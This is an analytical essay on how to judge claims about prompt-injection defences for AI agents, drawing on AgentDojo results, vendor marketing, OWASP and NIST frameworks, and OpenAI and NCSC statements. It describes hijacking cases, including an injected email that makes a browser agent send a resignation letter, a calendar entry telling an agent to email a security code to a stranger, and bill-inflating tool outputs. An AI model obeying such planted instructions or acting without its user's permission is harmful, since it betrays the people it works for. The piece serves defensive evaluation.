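Only Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem is about whether an agent has permission to act. The other three concern harmful content or behaviour in general. Bhatt and colleagues, for instance, give each prompt a single safety score, regardless of who wrote it.

Ball and colleagues' theorem is somewhat relevant to injected commands because it holds for any definition of harmful behaviour. A supplier could in principle hide an order to pay inside an ordinary-looking contract, if the company's model could unlock it. The table compares three ways of avoiding each result.

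| Result | Refusing | Verifying | Limiting actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical genuine and forged requests | Blocks the forgery but also the genuine request | Works if the check gives different results for the two | Reduces the damage, and allows cautious steps that are right in both cases |
| Filters much faster than the model | Works only if the filter also rejects ordinary prompts | Can exclude unknown senders, but not a dishonest user | Works where code can recognise the harmful action |
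| Defence trilemma | Works, because the theorem covers only rewriting | Works if the system can reject a prompt that fails the check | Works, because the theorem does not cover controls on the model's output |
| Undecidable output policies | Blocks everything forbidden, along with infinitely many permitted outputs | Works for a particular program if someone proves it safe | Works for listed actions that a monitor can see and stop |

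*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) also proves that no safeguard inside a model that processes instructions and data together can give a complete guarantee. The proof does not rule out protection from the system around the model.

Limiting an agent's actions offers some protection despite all of these results, but only for actions that code can check. With the approval records described earlier, a hidden puzzle in a contract couldn't make the purchasing assistant pay. But if a thief uses a clerk's stolen login to enter a false approval, the payment software receives exactly what the clerk would have sent, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem applies to the software instead of the assistant.

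## Studying the risk versus claiming to eliminate it

The purchasing company can't test every product that might protect its assistant, so it has to rely partly on what developers, researchers and public agencies publish. Some report a measurement, some claim a reduction in risk, and others offer a conditional guarantee, which is a property that holds whenever stated assumptions hold. A few claim to have eliminated the problem. The table gives an example of each kind of claim for a program that compares each payment with the finance department's approval records.

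| Kind of statement | Example | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | None of 300 attempts caused an unapproved payment | A record of the attempts and the scoring, detailed enough for someone else to repeat | A scoring error, or a repeat whose different result chance can't explain |
| Reduction in risk | The program prevents 90% of fraudulent payments | A comparison with and without the program, against attackers who adapt, along with its effect on honest payments | A fair comparison that finds a clearly smaller difference |
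| Conditional guarantee | No payment goes through without a matching record, as long as only finance can write to the records | A proof, and evidence that the assumptions hold in the installed system | An unmatched payment while every assumption held |
| Claim of elimination | The program stops payment fraud | A proof that covers every form of attack and relies on nothing that could fail in use | One fraudulent payment |

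If a new trick beats the program, the measurement is still true, because the 300 earlier attempts still failed. If a thief uses a clerk's stolen login to enter a false approval, the guarantee is also still true, because it assumes that only finance writes to the records, but the theft disproves any claim to have eliminated the risk.

A seller who claims to have eliminated prompt injection can often defend the claim after a failure by narrowing it. If a supplier's false statement leads an agent to pay an invoice, the seller can reply that this was fraud rather than prompt injection, or that the customer set the product up badly. A buyer can guard against this by agreeing with the seller in advance what would count as a failure.

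### Is the difference only wording?

On one view, these distinctions are mostly a matter of wording. All four examples in the table describe the same program, and replacing "none of 300 attempts" with "stops fraud" doesn't change its code. Buyers expect exaggeration from sellers and allow for it. Researchers pick flattering titles too. An honest list of limitations doesn't make a weak program stronger, so the company should examine the system and ignore the description.

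The opposing view is that scope, assumptions and openness to refutation are substantive differences, because they affect how people use a system. A company that believes its guard stops every injection may let the assistant pay invoices without approval, or stop phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details. If it knows only that the guard caught 90% of one kind of attack, it has a reason to keep both precautions. Outsiders can also test a claim that states its conditions, and correct it if it is wrong.

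The two views can be tested by asking the same five questions about real statements: which attacks they cover, whether the attackers adapted to the defence, what they assume, how much the defence reduces utility, and who benefits from the claim. If all five answers were the same for a careful study and a sales page, the two would differ only in wording.

### AgentDojo as a measuring instrument

Much of the evidence about defences comes from AgentDojo. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, part of a British government collection of AI tests, describes it as measuring both the utility and the robustness of agents that use tools on untrusted data. It covers attacks planted in tool results. Researchers can add tasks and attacks, but most published results use a fixed set, so whether the attackers adapt depends on who runs the test.

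A result on AgentDojo also depends on how vulnerable the agent was without the defence. When Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, the defence that checks tool calls against rules, no attack succeeded on the office tasks, but none had succeeded without Progent either. In one task, the user asked how many appointments they had on 15 May, and a calendar entry told the agent to email a security code to a stranger. The agent, a small open model, read the entry and answered the question without sending the email. It could carry out three of the six attack goals when asked directly, so a lack of ability only partly explains why no attack succeeded.

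Progent made the agent less useful on those tasks, cutting the share it completed under attack from 56% to 29%. That was its only effect there, yet a report that gave only the attack success rate with Progent running would have shown a perfect score. Progent did much more good on the Slack tasks, where it reduced successful attacks from 58% to 11%.

Benchmarks also have ordinary bugs. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified version of AgentDojo, fixes some errors in the original tasks, and AgentDojo's maintainers have since adopted most of the fixes. Scores from before and after the fixes may not be strictly comparable.

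AgentDojo's creators, at ETH Zurich, did not build it to sell a product. However, the people who publish scores on it are usually testing their own defence, and some of AgentDojo's creators later worked on CaMeL. This overlap is common in research and is one reason to give more weight to tests by outsiders.

### Why zero successes is not zero risk

Suppose each attack attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The probability that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

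*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, roughly one such test in twenty would still end without a success. An attacker who sent 10,000 messages at that rate could expect about 100 successes. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 attempts without a success.

Researchers often test defences on few attacks. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that run up the victim's bill. An attacker who controls one of the agent's tools pads its answers with extra text. The agent's software resends those answers to the model at every later step, and the provider charges for them each time. In the worst session, the total input was 14,293 times the size of the first call. The researchers' defence stopped all 41 recorded attacks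 under each of three settings. If the 41 were independent and typical, the defence could still miss up to 7% of such attacks. The three settings don't triple the sample, because each used the same attacks. The recorded attacks also couldn't react to the defence, so the test doesn't show how well it would work against attackers who adapt.

Attempts on the same target are rarely independent, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 showed, so repeating an attack adds less information than trying an unrelated one. If 300 attempts were ten tricks, each reworded thirty times, they might provide little more information than ten independent trials, for which the bound is 26%.

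A test that tries each target only once underestimates what real attackers can do, because they can often try again. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the US AI Safety Institute repeated its attacks.

Even many independent attempts support a conclusion only about attacks like those tested. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker who studies the defence and invents a new attack, as happened to most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. If every attempt was a command, the test also provides little evidence about false approvals.

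### What a proof adds

A defender of conditional guarantees can reply that a proof needs no sampling. Zhang and colleagues' defence includes a limit on total spending, which the software checks before each call to the model. If the software counts correctly, no attack, known or unknown, can spend much more than the limit. Running 41 more recordings would not strengthen that argument, though it might expose a bug in the counting. The LLMbda proof similarly covers every possible untrusted text, which no number of tests could do.

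The reply is correct, but a proof applies only to its own model of the system. The real banking tool may do something that the model leaves out, or an employee may paste a supplier's words into a request that the software treats as trusted. The company can then lose money even though the theorem is true. Measuring how often employees do this, or how often developers mislabel a tool, requires observation, so the questions about sampling still apply to the proof's assumptions.

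The CaMeL paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, is a useful test of the wording argument because it claims much less than the elimination its title suggests. It limits its security result to a stated threat model and reports that the defence reduced the number of tasks completed. Narisetty and colleagues recount that CaMeL's developers also built two attacks that leaked information from their own system. One used values that depended indirectly on a secret, and the other used errors that an attacker could trigger.

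The CaMeL paper therefore answers most of the five questions, even when the answer is unflattering. The attacks on AgentDojo were not tailored to CaMeL, and Google DeepMind benefits if people consider its agents safe. Someone who read only the title could be misled, which supports a complaint about the title. But the developers published enough for other researchers to check the design and find further flaws, as Garby and colleagues did.

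### What vendors promise

Pangea's LegalPwn report presents a test result and also comes close to claiming that the risk has been eliminated. In the test, Pangea's own product, AI Guard, flagged the attack "in all tested scenarios". Pangea did not publish the number of attempts or the false positive rate. The missing false positive rate matters more, because a guard that flags everything also catches every attack. DistilBERT, which flagged nearly every harmless contract, would probably have flagged every LegalPwn attack too.

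Pangea probably tested few different attacks. Its five test cases amount to about 13 distinct texts, if the guard examined only the user's message. Even if 13 independent trials produced no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 21%, and these texts were not independent. Pangea also did not describe anyone revising an attack to get past AI Guard.

At the end of the same report, the company says it "stops LLM security threats ranging from prompt injection to sensitive data leakage". The tests do not support so broad a claim. AI Guard may well have caught every LegalPwn attack, but those attacks are a single family that Pangea designed.

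Other vendors use similar language. Straiker's *OWASP just released its first Top 10 for agentic AI* describes a list of risks that includes hijacked goals and misused tools, then advertises guardrails that "detect and block these behaviors before they cause damage". The passage includes no success rate or conditions. Neither Pangea nor Straiker uses a word like "every" in these sentences, so one could read them as descriptions of what the products are for. But a buyer can't learn from either sentence how often the product fails.

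Softer wording doesn't necessarily solve this. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* advertises monitoring that "helps detect and prevent" the misuse of tools and privileges. This is more modest than "stops" but harder to refute, because a product that caught one attack in a hundred would still help. A sentence such as "caught 80% of adaptive attacks on these tasks and blocked 2% of honest work" would be a worse advertisement, but the company would learn more from it.

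So the five questions separate these sales pages from the better studies. The wording argument is right that a product might be excellent despite its advertising, but it assumes that buyers can examine the system instead, and few have the access or expertise to do so.

### Frameworks from OWASP and NIST

Vendors often use lists of risks to promote their products. Pangea, for example, advertises that it covers 8 of the 10 risks on a list by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. "Covering" a risk can mean anything from preventing it to having a feature with a related name. OWASP's ranking does not test products, so a risk's place on the list is evidence that it matters, but not that a particular product reduces it.

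OWASP published the 2026 version of its list of the top ten risks for language-model applications on 4 August and ranked prompt injection first, as it had in the two earlier versions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP acknowledged that prompt injection would not make the top ten if the ranking used recorded incidents alone. It said that security teams work hard to prevent these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database.

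That is plausible, but the same explanation could account for almost any low number. Attackers may also have had little to gain from early agents with few powers, or victims may not have noticed the attacks, which could easily happen with a slanted summary. OWASP could test its explanation by comparing organisations that defend against injection with similar ones that don't. If both had few incidents, defensive effort would not explain the low number.

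The evidence is stronger for excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. OWASP uses the term for giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in a release by OWASP (2026), says expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. A separate list for agents, which OWASP (2025) released the previous December, begins with goal hijacking and gives the example of hidden prompts that made assistants leak data.

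OWASP advises designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. This is a planning assumption, so it can be sensible even if no attack ever reaches a particular company.

Companies that sell AI security gain when customers worry about the risks on the OWASP list. WitnessAI and Evoke Security, which are both in that business, are among the project's new sponsors, and executives of several such companies praise the list in the release. The ranking could still be right, and OWASP did publish the incident data that count against the risk it ranked first.

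The US standards agency NIST has concentrated on measurement. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking". Its post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how to test for it. In January 2026, CAISI (2026) asked the public for advice on "measuring and improving" the security of agents, which is a more modest aim than eliminating the risk.

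CAISI sells no products, but as part of the US Department of Commerce it has some reason to welcome its own finding that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek remained more vulnerable than leading American ones. Outsiders can check that finding by testing the same models. Standards can also favour particular companies. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) points out that rules written around one architecture help the firms whose products already use it, while compliance costs fall harder on small firms. Of the organisations that replied to NIST, only a trade association for app developers raised this directly.

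### "Unlikely to ever be fully solved"

Two organisations with very different interests have said publicly that prompt injection may be permanent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns its web browser's agent, which can click and type in a user's accounts. OpenAI trained a model to attack this agent. The attacking model could try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise the attack before using it. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation.

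OpenAI used such discoveries to train a more resistant agent. But it compared prompt injection to scams and wrote that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". OpenAI's stated aim was to reduce the risk and make attacks more expensive.

OpenAI keeps to this position in a later post, from March 2026, which argues that filtering inputs is not enough and that designers should limit the damage a successful attack can do. Its example is an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. Like the supplier's false approval, the email falsely claimed that the assistant had full authorisation, in this case to retrieve and process employee records. It worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI expects that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist such manipulation better than a person, but it doesn't predict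 that the model would resist all of it.

The statement from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a December 2025 post by David C, is firmer in some places than in others. He writes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be, but he also tells security teams that it will remain a residual risk that no product can fully remove. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) uses the firmer version in its headline. The cautious version is easier to defend because David C's argument is about current language models and does not rule out a different design.

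David C also warns readers about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and advises them to prefer sellers who understand how their products reduce it. Pangea's description of itself would fail this test. He adds that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

The NCSC has since given similar advice. In May 2026 it contributed to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), joint guidance with Australian, American, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. The agencies suggest that organisations consider reducing or eliminating low-value repetitive work, since this may be less risky than handing it to an agent. The NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models had acted without permission. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls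 for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards, and is still preparing formal guidance.

OpenAI's statement is more credible because it seems to go against the company's interest in selling agents. But it could also serve that interest by leading customers to see a successful attack as bad luck instead of a defect. The December post advises users to limit the accounts an agent can access, give it narrow instructions and read its confirmation requests carefully. The advice is reasonable, but it leaves part of the defence to users, who approve many unsafe requests.

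The same post also gives no attack success rate for the browser agent before or after the new training, although OpenAI claims that its method can "materially reduce" the risk. The claim therefore lacks the comparison required by the standard in the table. A company that admits a problem is permanent should still measure how large it is.

### How careful work can mislead

Researchers who study the risk can mislead readers even when they promise nothing, most often by using a narrow benchmark. Suppose a defence is tested only on planted commands and lets 1% of them through. Every sentence in the paper may be accurate, but a purchasing manager may still take 1% as the risk from supplier contracts, where a false statement of approval is at least as likely as a command. Researchers can make this mistake less likely by naming the tested attacks in the abstract, next to the percentage.

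A defence can be worth having even if it does not stop every attack. Parameterised queries made one very common attack on databases rare, although other attacks remained possible. People can miss this when they read impossibility results too broadly. The theorem about filters that are much faster than the model, for example, does not show that a company's payment check will fail. But someone who knows only the headline that AI protections will always have holes might conclude that one defence is as good as another, or that spending money on any of them is pointless.

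News coverage can broaden a claim in the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* presents OpenAI's statement as casting doubt on the whole idea of AI agents. Whether it does depends on what the agent can do. A small remaining risk might rule out an assistant that can empty a bank account, but it would matter much less for one that can only summarise contracts for an employee who then reads the important clauses.
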